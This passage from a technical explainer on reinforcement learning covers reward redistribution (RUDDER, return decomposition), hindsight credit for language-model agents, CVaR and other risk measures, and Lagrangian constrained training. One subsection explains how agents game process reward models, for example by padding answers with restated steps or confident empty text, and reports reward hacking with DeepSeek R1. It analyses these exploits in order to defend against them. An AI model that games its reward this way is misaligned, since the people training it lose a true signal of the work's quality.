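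This is mathematically close to shaping without discounting, with the learned prediction as the potential, but the prediction can depend on the whole history, not just the current state.

If the predictions are perfect, no step has any expected future reward left. A perfect forecast already includes everything known at the time, so on average it will not change, and the average of all later payments is zero. In symbols, the expected reward for the step to (sₜ, aₜ) is

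q(sₜ, aₜ) − q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

where q is the value in the original problem. Given the previous state and action, the average of the first term equals the second, because all of the original reward comes at the end. The value of an action is then its average immediate reward, apart from an offset that is the same for every action in that state. The agent can find the best action by averaging immediate rewards, with no delay to bridge.

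The theorem requires that rewards not be discounted and that each episode's total reward stay the same. With γ = 0.99, moving a reward sixty steps earlier would raise its weight from about 55% to 100%, which could change which policy is best. When both conditions hold, the best policy stays the same even if the predictions are poor, as long as the agent takes all later rewards into account, including the correction at the end. An agent that looks only at immediate rewards learns faster but depends on accurate predictions. Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe versions of both kinds, including one that estimates the remaining future reward and adds it back. The ideal redistribution also depends on the policy, so the network has to keep learning as the agent improves.

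### When late states explain away early actions

Standard theory assumes that the current state contains everything needed to predict what comes next. In a task with a single final reward, the last state must therefore record whatever earlier actions contributed to that reward. If a game shows the number of keys collected in a corner of the screen, a network can predict the final score from the last picture alone. Its prediction need not depend on the earlier moments when the agent picked up the keys, so those actions get no credit. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this the explaining away problem.

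To fix this, they give the network the differences between consecutive states instead of the states themselves, so the key counter shows up only when it changes. This works fully only if the differences are statistically independent, meaning that none contains information about earlier ones. On Atari games, they used the pixel differences between frames but also included the current frame, which can bring the problem back. They still found explaining away in one game, Double Dunk.

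### RUDDER on artificial tasks

One of the team's tests, called The Choice, checks whether an agent can distinguish the effect of a single decision from luck. The agent's first action puts it on a plus side or a minus side. It then moves randomly between "charged" and "neutral" states, regardless of its actions. The final reward combines a fixed bonus for having chosen plus with an amount that depends on how often the agent visited charged states, corrected to average zero. Only the bonus distinguishes the two first actions, and longer episodes add noise that makes it harder to detect. The table gives the average number of episodes needed to learn the right choice, over 100 trials.

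| Delay in steps | RUDDER | Monte Carlo | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,520 | 10,921 | 66,141 |
| 20 | 3,814 | 22,911 | 171,572 |
| 35 | 3,850 | 50,464 | 383,422 |

These figures appear in the paper's section on The Choice and compare the methods listed there, although their caption uses the name of another task, "grid world".

At a delay of 35, RUDDER is about 13 times as fast as Monte Carlo and 100 times as fast as Q-learning. Q-learning's learning time on this task grows less than exponentially with the delay, although Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe RUDDER's advantage over it as exponential. Doubling the delay from 10 to 20 multiplies Q-learning's time by 2.6, and doubling it again to 40 multiplies it by 2.7, to 466,531 episodes. Under exponential growth, the second factor would have been about 6.7.

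RUDDER's time hardly changes because the network's input includes each visit to a charged state, so the network can assign that piece of luck to the step where it happened. This is a favourable case. If the luck comes from something the data do not record, such as the weather's effect on an ice-cream seller's sales, the network cannot assign it to any step and has to average it out over many episodes, as any other regression would.

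A task called Trace-Back compares RUDDER with reward shaping. Moving up and then right gives the agent a reward of −50 immediately and 150 at the end, while any other opening gives 50 immediately and nothing later. The remaining moves are random and don't affect the return. At a delay of 20 steps, RUDDER needed about 1,050 episodes. Standard potential-based shaping needed between 170,000 and 190,000, depending on the potential, which was hardly better than the 187,000 for Q-learning with eligibility traces and no shaping. Look-back advice, a variant of shaping, needed about 36,000, the fewest of the methods compared with RUDDER.

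The comparison is less fair to shaping than it looks. The team derived three potentials from RUDDER's own predictions, but none was the expected remaining reward, which is the potential that removes the delay in the corridor example. One came close but also counted the reward already received, so the immediate 50 for a wrong opening still looked attractive. The team also says that Monte Carlo methods would solve Trace-Back very quickly, but leaves them out because they do not carry information back from step to step.

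### RUDDER on Atari games

The larger test covered 52 Atari games. The team trained agents with proximal policy optimisation for 200 million frames, with and without RUDDER, using three random seeds for each setup. Agents with RUDDER learned faster in 32 games and slower in 20. At the end of training they scored higher in 29 and lower in 23. If RUDDER made no difference and each game were a coin toss, a final split at least that uneven would happen about half the time.

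The team expected RUDDER to help mainly in games with long delays and picked out four of them. The final score rose from 56 to 192 in Bowling, from 1,616 to 4,770 in Seaquest, from 616 to 1,827 in Solaris, and from 820 to 1,350 in Venture. In Seaquest, a submarine game, RUDDER rewarded surfacing to refill oxygen, which the game does not reward directly. These gains are large, but they come from only three seeds per game.

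Some scores also fell sharply, from 102,916 to 23,367 in Gopher and from 32,383 to 15,068 in Hero. The team attributed most of the failures to the LSTM, which in Hero changed its prediction, and therefore gave rewards, where nothing relevant had happened. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the first reward is very hard to find, both agents scored zero. Redistribution needs some successes to learn from, so it cannot help when the agent never reaches the reward. The team also warns that RUDDER may not help when rewards are immediate, because training the network takes extra time.

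### Fitting step rewards to totals

Later methods mostly drop the step-by-step prediction and use the regression that Jia and colleagues analysed, fitting step rewards directly to the episode totals. This takes a lot of computation on long episodes, because the model must evaluate every step to fit a single total.

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, reduced the cost by sampling. For an episode with T steps and total R, their method picks K steps at random, adds up their fitted rewards r̂, multiplies the sum by T/K to estimate the total, and minimises

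(R − (T/K) · sum of r̂ over the K sampled steps)²

On average, this loss equals the squared error of the full regression plus a penalty:

T² · Var(r̂) · (1/K) · (1 − (K − 1)/(T − 1))

Here Var(r̂) is the variance of the fitted rewards within the episode. The penalty disappears when K = T and is strongest when K = 1, where it pushes the method towards giving every step the same reward. With 1,000 steps, 64 samples and fitted rewards that have a standard deviation of 0.1, the penalty is about 146, roughly the loss from missing the episode's total by 12.

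A hundred episodes of 1,000 steps contain 100,000 steps but only 100 totals, so a flexible model can match the totals in countless ways, most of them useless to the agent. The penalty helps by selecting a smooth solution, and Ren and colleagues found that performance depended heavily on it. The penalty suits tasks in which many steps contribute a little, but if a single action determines the outcome, it makes that action harder to find.

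Researchers usually test these methods on robots that run, hop or swim in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The agent normally receives a reward at every step, largely for forward movement. In these tests, it instead receives the sum of those rewards at the end of an episode, which can last up to 1,000 steps.

*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests a method named Diaster on seven of these tasks. Diaster cuts each episode in two at a random point and trains a network to score the two parts so that their scores add up to the episode's total reward. Each step's reward is the change in the first part's score when that step is added to it. A second network then averages these changes into a reward that depends only on the current state and action.

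Diaster did better than RUDDER on all seven tasks in learning curves averaged over five random seeds. It also learned faster than randomized return decomposition on most of them, but did slightly worse on one where a humanoid robot has to stand up. Lin and colleagues varied the number of cuts on four tasks. One or five cuts worked best, while no cuts or a cut at every step did poorly.

A very simple method did well in the same comparison. It rewards each state and action based on the total reward of the episode it came from, without working out which steps mattered, and it too was slightly ahead of Diaster on the standing-up task. The tasks help explain this result. In most of them, the withheld reward is for something the robot does all the time, and the total really is a sum of step rewards. They are good tests of recovering hidden step rewards, but they don't test well whether a method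 can find one decisive action among hundreds or handle outcomes that depend on luck.

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation*, add the assumption that similar states and actions earn similar rewards. They model the rewards as a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which a function called the kernel sets how closely the rewards of two steps are related. In each episode, the method compares the current estimate for a step with the episode's total reward minus the estimates for all other steps. The difference is the error in the predicted total, so it is the same for every step. A single episode is therefore not enough to identify which step's estimate was wrong, and the kernel determines how the method spreads the error across steps.

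The choice of kernel greatly affects performance. The most common kernel did best in three of the four tasks and worst in the fourth, a walking robot. Xiao and Yu report better learning curves than randomized return decomposition on all four tasks over five runs, but they chose these tasks because the tasks suited the method, and they did not compare it with Diaster.

### Hindsight credit for language-model agents

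The credit assignment problem came back in 2025 and 2026, when researchers began training language models on long tasks such as shopping on a website or searching for information over several rounds. GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same advantage, so it rewards even a pointless click on the way to a successful purchase. It also compares every action with the average score from the start of the task, even when the agent is one step from the end.

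Hindsight offers a way to tell the actions apart. If an agent chooses an action in 20% of its visits to a state, but in 60% of the visits that end in success, the action probably helped. Bayes' rule gives the exact relation:

P(success | s, a) = P(success | s) · P(a | s, success) / π(a | s)

Here the ratio is 0.6/0.2 = 3, so choosing the action triples the chance of success from that state. Harutyunyan and colleagues introduced this form of credit assignment in 2019. They trained a separate model to estimate the probability of each action given the outcome.

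Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, let the language model generate this credit itself. Their method, HCAPO, works as follows:

1. Run a group of attempts at the same task and compute the usual GRPO advantage for each.
2. For each action, add the successful outcome to the prompt and compute how probable the model now finds the action it took.
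3. Divide this probability by its average over all actions in the attempt, and limit the result to a fixed range.
4. Multiply by the attempt's discounted return, normalise within the group, and add a weighted share of the result to the GRPO advantage. In successful attempts, drop any negative correction.

The second step needs no new text, only one pass over the existing text, and takes about 8% of training time.

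The third step departs from Bayes' rule, which divides by the probability of the same action without hindsight. Suppose an attempt contains three routine actions with probability 0.9, with or without hindsight, and one decisive action whose probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6 with hindsight. The correct ratios are 1, 1, 1 and 3. HCAPO instead divides each hindsight probability by their average, 0.825, and gets about 1.09 for each routine action and 0.73 for the decisive one. It can therefore give the most credit to the most predictable actions. Dropping negative corrections keeps the decisive action from losing credit, but doesn't give it the extra credit it should get. If a failed attempt scores 0, multiplying the ratio by the return also gives 0, so good steps in that attempt get no credit from hindsight.

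Using Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, Tan and colleagues report 91.4% success on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation, compared with 77.6% for GRPO. An optional version of their method that spreads credit over neighbouring steps reached 96.9%. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, success rose from 66.1% to 73.8%, and agents needed about 5.8 steps per task instead of 7.8.

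GiGPO, a 2025 method that compares actions taken from the same state in different attempts, achieves most of this gain without hindsight, reaching 90.8% on ALFWorld and 72.8% on WebShop. HCAPO's lead of about one percentage point is smaller than the spread between its three random seeds. The GRPO and GiGPO figures also come from earlier papers, not new runs. On seven question-answering benchmarks, the paper reports an average of 48.3% for HCAPO and 47.2% for GiGPO, but the seven HCAPO scores it lists average 47.3%. The evidence that step-level credit helps these agents is therefore stronger than the evidence for any one way of computing it.

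### Process reward models and how agents can game them

Process reward models, the step-scoring models from the first section, often learn from human judgements of individual steps. Unlike HCAPO, they can credit a correct step in a failed attempt. Tan and colleagues avoid them because human labels are expensive, the scores are noisy, and the models become less reliable on tasks unlike those in their training data.

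The agent can also learn to exploit the scores. Suppose a process reward model gives about 0.9 to any step that looks sound, and the training reward is the sum of the scores. A solution with ten good steps earns about 9. The agent can earn about 18 by adding ten more steps that restate earlier ones. The agent that rode its bicycle in circles exploited its reward in the same way. When DeepSeek's developers described their R1 reasoning model in 2025, they listed process reward models among their unsuccessful attempts, partly because training against them led to reward hacking.

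Telescoping offers some protection. Suppose the scorer instead predicts the chance that the final answer will be right, and the agent's reward at each step is the change in that prediction. Restating earlier work then earns nothing, because the prediction stays the same. A confident but empty paragraph that raises the prediction from 0.5 to 0.95 earns 0.45. When the answer turns out to be wrong, the final correction subtracts 0.95, and the total for the episode is zero, as it should be.

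The protection works only if training counts that final correction against the empty paragraph, which requires waiting for the outcome and accepting its noise. Learning from immediate rewards alone made RUDDER fast when its predictions were good, but an agent trained that way would still learn to write the empty paragraph.

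## Risk measures in the training objective

Reward shaping and redistribution, used correctly, do not change which policy has the highest average return. But some designers would accept a lower average to avoid an occasional disaster. Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019), in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, give the example of a patient who needs a knee replacement. She will have the operation only once or twice, so she may care more about the range of possible results than about the average over hundreds of operations. In such cases, designers can replace the mean in the training objective with a risk measure, which is another summary of the distribution of returns.

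### Four risk measures

Let R be the return of a whole episode. The variance penalty subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean:

mean(R) − λ · Var(R)

The Sharpe ratio, which investors use to compare funds, divides the mean of the return R by the standard deviation of R. Investors usually subtract the return on a safe asset from R first.

mean(R) / √Var(R)

Entropic risk averages exponentials of the return, so bad returns weigh much more than good ones. For small β, it is close to a variance penalty with λ = β/2.

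−(1/β) · ln(mean of exp(−βR))

CVaR at level α is the average return over the worst fraction α of episodes:

CVaR_α(R) = mean of R, given R ≤ q_α

Here q_α is the α-quantile, the value that returns stay at or below in a fraction α of episodes.

Suppose policy A always returns 1, while policy B returns 2.2 in 95% of episodes and −20 in the other 5%. Policy C is B's mirror image, returning −0.02 in 95% of episodes and 22.18 in 5%.

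| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.1 | 1 | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| Sharpe ratio | infinite | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.1 | 1 | −1.24 | 0.44 |
| 5% CVaR | 1 | −20 | −0.02 |

An agent trained on the mean prefers B to A, and one trained on the 5% CVaR strongly prefers A. The variance penalty and the Sharpe ratio give B and C the same score because they penalize surprise gains as much as surprise losses. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2015) note in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* that measures based on mean and variance tend to underestimate the risk of rare catastrophes. A variance penalty can even reject a policy that never does worse than the alternative, which entropic risk and CVaR never do. For example, at λ = 0.1, a policy that returns 1 or 31 with equal probability scores −6.5, below A's score of 1.

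The formula for CVaR needs care when many episodes have the same return. The 10% quantile of B is 2.2, and all of B's returns are 2.2 or less, so the formula would average over every episode. An equivalent form for continuous returns, from Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), also works here:

CVaR_α(R) = the maximum over y of: y − (1/α) · mean of max(y − R, 0)

For B at 10%, the best y is 2.2, which gives 2.2 − 10 × 0.05 × 22.2 = −8.9. This is the average of −20 and 2.2, since half of the worst 10% of episodes are disasters.

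### The differential Sharpe ratio

The Sharpe ratio for a year of trading can't be calculated until the year is over. It is also not a sum of daily scores, so an algorithm that requires a reward at each step cannot use it directly. In the late 1990s, John Moody and Matthew Saffell trained trading agents with a per-step version, the differential Sharpe ratio.

They start from two running averages. If xₜ is the profit on day t, in per cent, then M tracks the average profit and K the average squared profit:

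Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ + η(xₜ − Mₜ₋₁)

Kₜ = Kₜ₋₁ + η(xₜ² − Kₜ₋₁)

The step size η determines how quickly old days fade. At η = 0.01, the averages mostly reflect the last few months. The variance is K − M², so the running Sharpe ratio is S = M/√(K − M²). By the rules of calculus, small changes dM and dK alter S by

(K · dM − ½M · dK) / (K − M²)^(3/2)

A new day changes M by η(xₜ − Mₜ₋₁) and K by η(xₜ² − Kₜ₋₁). Substituting these and dividing by η gives the reward:

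Dₜ = [Kₜ₋₁(xₜ − Mₜ₋₁) − ½Mₜ₋₁(xₜ² − Kₜ₋₁)] / (Kₜ₋₁ − Mₜ₋₁²)^(3/2)

The running Sharpe ratio then rises by about ηDₜ on day t, so the rewards over a period add up to roughly its total change. A designer could instead reward the exact change in the Sharpe ratio of the whole history, but after ten years one more day would hardly move that ratio, so the same trade would earn far less reward than in the first month. A fixed η keeps the rewards on a similar scale.

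For a policy with an average daily profit of 0.05% and a standard deviation of 1%, a 5% gain in a day receives a reward of 4.36, and a 5% loss receives −5.66. Very large gains receive smaller rewards than moderate ones because they raise the variance. The reward peaks at a daily return of K/M, the average squared return divided by the average return. This is about 20% here, but only 2.5% for a policy that averages 0.5% a day with the same standard deviation. Moody and Saffell also derived a version that counts only losses as risk.

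If daily profits are roughly normal, over 99% of the variation in Dₜ for the first of these policies comes directly from the day's profit. The differential Sharpe ratio is therefore about as noisy as the profit itself, and comparing two trading policies in the earlier example would still take about 25 years. Because the reward depends on M and K, the agent's state must also include them.

### The risk of an episode and the risk of a step

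The differential Sharpe ratio measures the variation in daily profits. Designers may care more about the risk of the whole return, which can be very different. Suppose a farmer gains or loses 10 on this week's wheat price, and a futures contract pays the opposite amount next week. The two-week total is always zero and so has no risk, but a penalty on each week's variance would apply in both weeks.

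Adding up the CVaR of each step can also overstate an episode's risk. If each of 100 independent steps has a 1% chance of losing 1, the 5% CVaR of a single step is −0.2, and the sum over all steps is −20. The 5% CVaR of the whole episode is only about −3.4, because even the worst episodes rarely contain more than a few losses. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) points out that the CVaR of the whole return does not split into a CVaR problem at each step. Methods that calculate each step's value from the next step's value therefore cannot be applied to it directly.

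The best policy under CVaR may also depend on what has already happened. Suppose an episode begins with a 5% chance of a loss of 10, and the agent then chooses between A and B from the example above.

| Policy | 5% CVaR of the whole return |
|---|---|
| Always A | −9 |
| Always B | −20.5 |
| B after a loss, A otherwise | −8.91 |

After the early loss, the episode is already among the worst 5%. Only the average within that group matters, so B's slightly higher mean makes it the better choice. After a good start, choosing B would create new disasters. An agent that cannot see the earlier reward cannot tell these two cases apart. Maximising CVaR can also produce an agent that gambles after a loss, so designers should consider whether they want that behaviour.

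The standard solution is to add the total reward so far to the state. With y fixed in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, the agent's only reward signal is then a penalty at the end for any shortfall below y. Luo and Delage note that this makes the reward sparse. Many researchers therefore train policies that ignore the earlier rewards. Keramati and colleagues do so and report that such policies typically still achieve a high CVaR.

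### Why risk aversion does not reduce noise

Designers use a risk measure to express which distribution of outcomes they prefer. It does not make estimates from a limited number of episodes more accurate, and it usually makes them less accurate. The 5% CVaR, for example, is the average return over the worst 5% of episodes, and a batch of 400 contains only 20 of those. If returns are normally distributed, estimating the 5% CVaR as precisely as the mean takes about six times as many episodes, and heavier tails require even more.

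Measurement error causes a different problem. Suppose policy A still always earns 1, but a careless grader adds normally distributed noise with mean zero and a standard deviation of 5. The noise averages out of the mean, but the recorded 5% CVaR is about 1 − 2.06 × 5 = −9.3, however many episodes the designers collect. If another policy always earns 0 and the grader scores it exactly, an agent maximizing CVaR will choose it over A. A variance penalty also turns zero-mean noise into systematic error. Before using a risk measure, designers therefore need to know whether the variation comes from the outcomes or from the measurement.

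Risk aversion can sometimes reduce noise indirectly. A cautious policy may avoid the situations where returns vary most, so later batches contain less noise, but the agent has to find that policy first.

### The CVaR policy gradient

Tamar and colleagues derived a policy gradient for CVaR. A change in the policy's parameters shifts the distribution of returns and also moves the quantile q_α. Because the probability of a return below the quantile is always α, the effect of the moving quantile can be written in terms of the shifting distribution. The result is

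∇CVaR_α = mean of (R − q_α) · (u₁ + … + u_T), given R ≤ q_α

where uₜ is, as before, the parameter change that makes the action taken at step t more likely. In practice, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Run N episodes and sort them by return.
2. Use the return of the episode in position αN, counting from the worst, as the estimate of q_α.
3. For every episode at or below this value, multiply R − q_α by the sum of its uₜ.
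4. Add up the results and divide by αN.

Suppose α = 5% and the five lowest returns among 100 episodes are −20, −12, −8, −5 and −4. Their weights are then −16, −8, −4, −1 and 0, and the other 95 episodes have no effect. No weight is ever positive, so the algorithm makes bad episodes less likely but never directly reinforces good ones.

The baseline here must be the quantile, unlike in REINFORCE, where any constant works. Tamar and colleagues give an example in which leaving it out makes the gradient error arbitrarily large. Estimating the quantile from a batch of N samples adds a bias that shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N.

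The larger problem is that few episodes contribute to training. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) puts the loss in sample efficiency at a factor of 1/α compared with training on the mean, which is 20 at α = 5% and 100 at α = 1%.

### Blindness to success

Greenberg and colleagues also show that an agent trained on CVaR can stop learning. Their example is a maze with a short path and a long path to a target worth 16 points. The agent loses a point for each step, up to 32. In 20% of episodes, a guard on the short path also takes a random number of points, averaging 32. The expected loss to the guard is 6.4 points, less than the loss from the long path's extra steps. The short path therefore has the higher mean return, but the long path has the higher 5% CVaR.

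At the start of training, the agent took the short path in about 70% of episodes and the long path in about 10%. Training on CVaR taught it to avoid the guard, and the long path's share rose as high as 50%. These successful episodes did not affect the policy because none was among the worst 5%. In the worst 5%, the agent met neither the guard nor the target and scored exactly −32.

When all the worst episodes have the same return, that return is also the quantile q_α. The difference R − q_α is then zero for each of them, and the better episodes have no weight, so the whole gradient is zero. Greenberg and colleagues call this failure to learn from good episodes "blindness to success."

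Their theorem covers any policy for which at least a fraction β of episodes share the lowest return, with β greater than α. The chance that the estimated quantile rises above this flat part of the distribution in any of the next n updates is at most

n · exp(−2N(β − α)²)

With 400 episodes per update, α = 5% and β = 25%, the chance of escape over a million updates is about one in 80 million. At one point in the maze, β was about 90%. Larger batches make escape less likely because they estimate the quantile more accurately. The theorem assumes that a zero gradient leaves the policy unchanged. Optimisers with momentum keep changing the policy for a while after the gradient reaches zero, but in the maze this was not enough to escape.

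### Scheduled risk aversion and harder conditions

Greenberg and colleagues' remedy, CeSoR, combines two changes:

- The risk level starts at 100%, which includes every episode, and falls steadily to the target over the first 80% of training. Early on, the agent can therefore learn from its successes.
- A sampler looks for the conditions behind the worst returns and uses them more often in training. In the maze, it raises the guard's frequency and toll. A fifth of the episodes keep the original conditions, and the algorithm reweights the others to correct for the change.

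Both the schedule and the sampler are necessary. With the schedule alone, the agent learned the short path and had stopped trying the long one by the time the risk level had fallen. The agent remained blind to success when it used only the sampler. The table gives the test scores in the maze.

| Training method | Mean | 5% CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 4 | −63 |
| Standard CVaR gradient | −32 | −32 |
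| CeSoR | 2 | −7 |

The standard CVaR agent beat the mean-trained agent on CVaR by never reaching the target. CeSoR learned the long path and gave up only 2 points of average return. An algorithm that learns the whole distribution of returns, also trained on CVaR, matched the standard CVaR agent's score of −32 on both average return and CVaR.

In a driving game, the agent followed an erratic car that braked hard in about 4% of episodes. CeSoR reduced the average loss in the worst 1% of episodes (the 1% CVaR) by 28% compared with the other methods. Standard CVaR training did worse on this measure than training on the mean.

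Standard CVaR training was more useful in a task where the agent rents servers to handle rare surges in demand. From the percentages Greenberg and colleagues report, the CVaR-trained agent's cost in the worst 1% of episodes was about a third lower than the mean-trained agent's, but its average cost was about 60% higher. It kept eight servers running at all times, while the CeSoR agent usually ran five and added more when needed. The CeSoR agent's cost in the worst 1% of episodes was 44% below the mean-trained agent's, and its average cost was only 7% higher.

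The published distributions show how returns vary between test episodes but not between repeated training runs, so the exact gaps are uncertain. The method also needs some control over the training conditions. Researchers can set a simulator to send more guards or brake more often, but they can't make complications more frequent in a hospital.

### Adding a quantile gradient

Luo and Delage's remedy does not require control over the environment. It uses the fact that CVaR is the average of all quantiles below level α. They maximise

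(1 − ω) · CVaR_α(R) + ω · (average of q_β for β between 0 and α)

Both terms are the same quantity, so the objective does not change, but the algorithm computes their gradients differently. It uses Tamar and colleagues' formula for the first term. For the second, it learns a table of quantiles for each state, using data from every step of every episode.

The algorithm starts each episode with a quantile level between 0 and α and updates that level as rewards arrive. Suppose the agent is in a state where the 10% quantile of the return is −5, and it receives a reward of −3. Without discounting, it needs −2 from the remaining steps to reach −5. The algorithm finds the quantile level that corresponds to −2 in the next state and uses that level from then on. It reinforces an action if the chance of ending below the target is smaller than the current level, so the agent can learn from good episodes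 as well as from the worst ones.

Luo and Delage tested this on three simulated tasks (a maze, a moon lander and a balancing pole), with 10 random seeds and 20 episodes per update. They started ω at 0.5, and set α to 10% in the maze and 20% in the other two tasks. At 10%, the standard CVaR gradient uses two episodes per update. One of these sets the quantile and has zero weight, which leaves one episode to learn from.

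In each task, one region adds random reward, and a cautious agent should avoid it. The noise has a standard deviation of 30 per visit to one square in the maze task, 100 for landing on the right-hand side in the lander task, and 10 per step on part of the track in the pole task. In the maze, the standard CVaR gradient failed, while the new method quickly settled on the longer, safer path. In the lander task, only the new method landed on the side without the added noise almost every time. In the pole task, the new method was cautious and earned high returns, while the standard gradient was cautious but learned slowly.

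The closest competitor was return capping, a 2025 method by Mead and colleagues. It limits the episode's total to the α-quantile of the best policy and pays out the capped total step by step:

min(total so far, q_α) − min(previous total, q_α)

These rewards telescope, so their sum depends only on the final capped return. The agent can learn from every episode. Designers have to know or guess the quantile in advance. Luo and Delage supplied it in the maze and tuned it in the other tasks. Agents trained with return capping reached high returns but did not always learn to avoid the noisy region.

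In the lander and pole tasks, the added noise has mean zero, so the agent can avoid it without lowering its average return. These tasks test whether an algorithm detects risk more than how well it trades risk against reward. There is also no proof that the quantile updates lead to the best policy from any starting point. In the lander and pole tasks, Luo and Delage reduced ω to zero during training, after which the method is the standard CVaR gradient again.

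### Training on risk or checking it afterwards

If designers care about the worst cases, an agent trained on the mean has the wrong objective, and more data will not fix that. In Greenberg and colleagues' maze, checking the mean-trained agent's CVaR would have revealed the problem but would not have made the agent take the long path.

CVaR also offers some protection against wrong probabilities. It equals the lowest mean return that an adversary could cause by making any outcome up to 1/α times as likely. At α = 5%, the adversary could raise the probability of B's disaster from 5% to 100%. Designers who suspect that their simulator makes market crashes too rare may want this protection.

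The main argument for training on the mean is that training on CVaR takes more data. If a disaster happens once in 1,000 episodes, a batch of 400 has a two-in-three chance of containing none. The worst 5% of the batch then reflect only ordinary bad luck, so training on them doesn't teach the agent to avoid the disaster. Checking risk separately also takes many episodes, but designers can collect thousands from a finished policy, whereas the CVaR gradient needs new tail episodes for every update.

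Who bears the risk also matters. Over 10,000 independent episodes, B has about a 97% chance of a higher total than A, so a company making that many small, unrelated decisions can reasonably choose by the mean. The knee patient cannot spread her risk this way, and neither can a fund whose positions all fall in the same crash.

Designers can also train on the mean while requiring the CVaR to stay above a limit, using the constraints described in the next section. Training directly on CVaR makes most sense when a simulator can easily produce many bad episodes, and the maze results suggest using one of the remedies even then. With only a few hundred real outcomes, it is usually better to train on the mean and compare several policies' worst cases on separate data. At least one of those policies should be deliberately cautious, since training on the mean alone may produce only variations on the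 short path.

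## Proxies and monitored measures beside the main objective

Designers usually record several quantities besides the return. A podcast service, for instance, can count clicks, first-week listening, complaints and cancelled subscriptions long before it knows 60-day listening. Designers can use such a signal in five main ways, each of which affects the policy differently.

| Use of the second signal | Effect on the policy |
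|---|---|
| Add it to the reward with a fixed weight | The agent trades it against the main reward at a fixed rate |
| Set a limit on it | The agent raises the main reward as far as the limit allows |
| Use it to predict the late outcome | The agent pursues the prediction instead of the outcome |
| Have the network predict it as a side task | The agent's goal stays the same, but its network may learn more useful features |
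| Only record it | Training ignores it, and the policy changes only if the designers step in |

### A fixed weight or a limit

Suppose a courier company trains an agent to drive its vans. A fast policy earns 10 per trip but damages the goods on 10% of trips. A careful policy earns 6 and damages nothing. The company accepts damage on at most 5% of trips. With a fixed weight w, the agent maximises

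average earnings − w · damage rate

The fast policy scores 10 − 0.1w and the careful one scores 6, so the agent drives fast if w is below 40 and carefully if w is above 40. The best policy within the limit drives fast on a random half of the trips and has an average reward of 8. No value of w makes this policy the only optimal one, because at w = 40 every mixture of the two policies scores the same.

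Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a similar example and argue that fixed weights are often the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements, though they don't object to them for preferences. A weight sets the trade-off between objectives, so designers have to find by trial and error which weight produces the level they want. In one case, where at least half of a neural network's parameters had to be zero, a search over weights took seven full training runs, while a constrained method can meet the requirement in one. A limit is also easier to audit. Anyone can check whether damage stayed below 5%, but lowering a weight relaxes the requirement in a way that looks like routine tuning.

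### Training with a Lagrange multiplier

The usual way to train under a limit is to adjust the weight automatically during training. This adjustable weight is called a Lagrange multiplier, written λ.

1. Start with λ = 0.
2. Run a batch of episodes and measure the cost c, here the damage rate.
3. Compare c with the limit d and set λ to max(0, λ + η(c − d)), where η is a step size. The multiplier rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.
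4. Update the policy to raise the average reward minus λ times the cost.
5. Return to step 2.

A fixed weight is the special case η = 0. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) reports training a language model under a limit on harmful answers. As intended, the multiplier rose until measured harm fell below the limit and then came down.

In the courier example with η = 100, each batch of fast driving adds 5 to λ, which passes 40 after nine batches. If the agent always adopts the best policy for the current λ, it then switches to careful driving, λ falls, and the agent keeps alternating between the two. The damage rate averages about 5% over many batches, but training may stop while the agent is using the fast policy.

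*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) makes this objection for language models. The guarantees for multipliers hold only on average over the policies that training passes through, and nobody can average the parameters of a large model. The paper instead uses a fixed penalty that applies only to the excess over the limit:

average earnings − w · max(0, damage rate − 5%)

Any w above 40 now makes the half-and-half mixture the best policy, so the designers only need a weight that is large enough. However, this penalty is sensitive to noise. In a batch of 100 trips, the measured damage rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so when the true rate is exactly 5%, the penalty switches on and off by chance. A multiplier with a small step size averages these errors over many batches.

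*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) keeps the multiplier but includes it in the agent's state and continues to update it after training. The courier's agent would then drive fast until damage built up and carefully until it fell, and this switching would produce the right mixture of fast and careful driving.

Multipliers also tend to overshoot. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains that the standard update responds only to the accumulated violation, so agents break the limit during training. The paper adds terms that respond to the current violation and how fast it is changing. Delay makes overshooting worse. If customers report damage sixty days late, the multiplier responds to the policy of two months ago.

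A limit on an average still allows individual cases to exceed it. *LACONIC* (2026), for example, limits the average length of a language model's answers, so that hard problems can still get long ones. Designers who care about the worst cases can instead limit the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average over a chosen fraction of the worst cases.

### Rewards and costs under GRPO

GRPO needs extra care when reward and cost are combined into one number, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half of 64 answers are right and one breaks a rule. The reward then has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the cost has one of about 0.12, so with equal multipliers the cost has about a quarter of the reward's influence. Changing one multiplier also changes the standard deviation of the combined number, and with it the influence of every other term.

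Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, standardise reward and cost separately before combining them, so the multipliers directly set the relative influence of the two. They tested this on a grid world with lava and a limited battery, a driving benchmark and maths problems, and report that it kept to the limits better without hurting task performance. But rare violations now weigh heavily, because a single violation among 64 answers has a standardised cost of 7.9. Girgis and colleagues also acknowledge that the method no longer optimises exactly the original objective.

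### Learning from a side task

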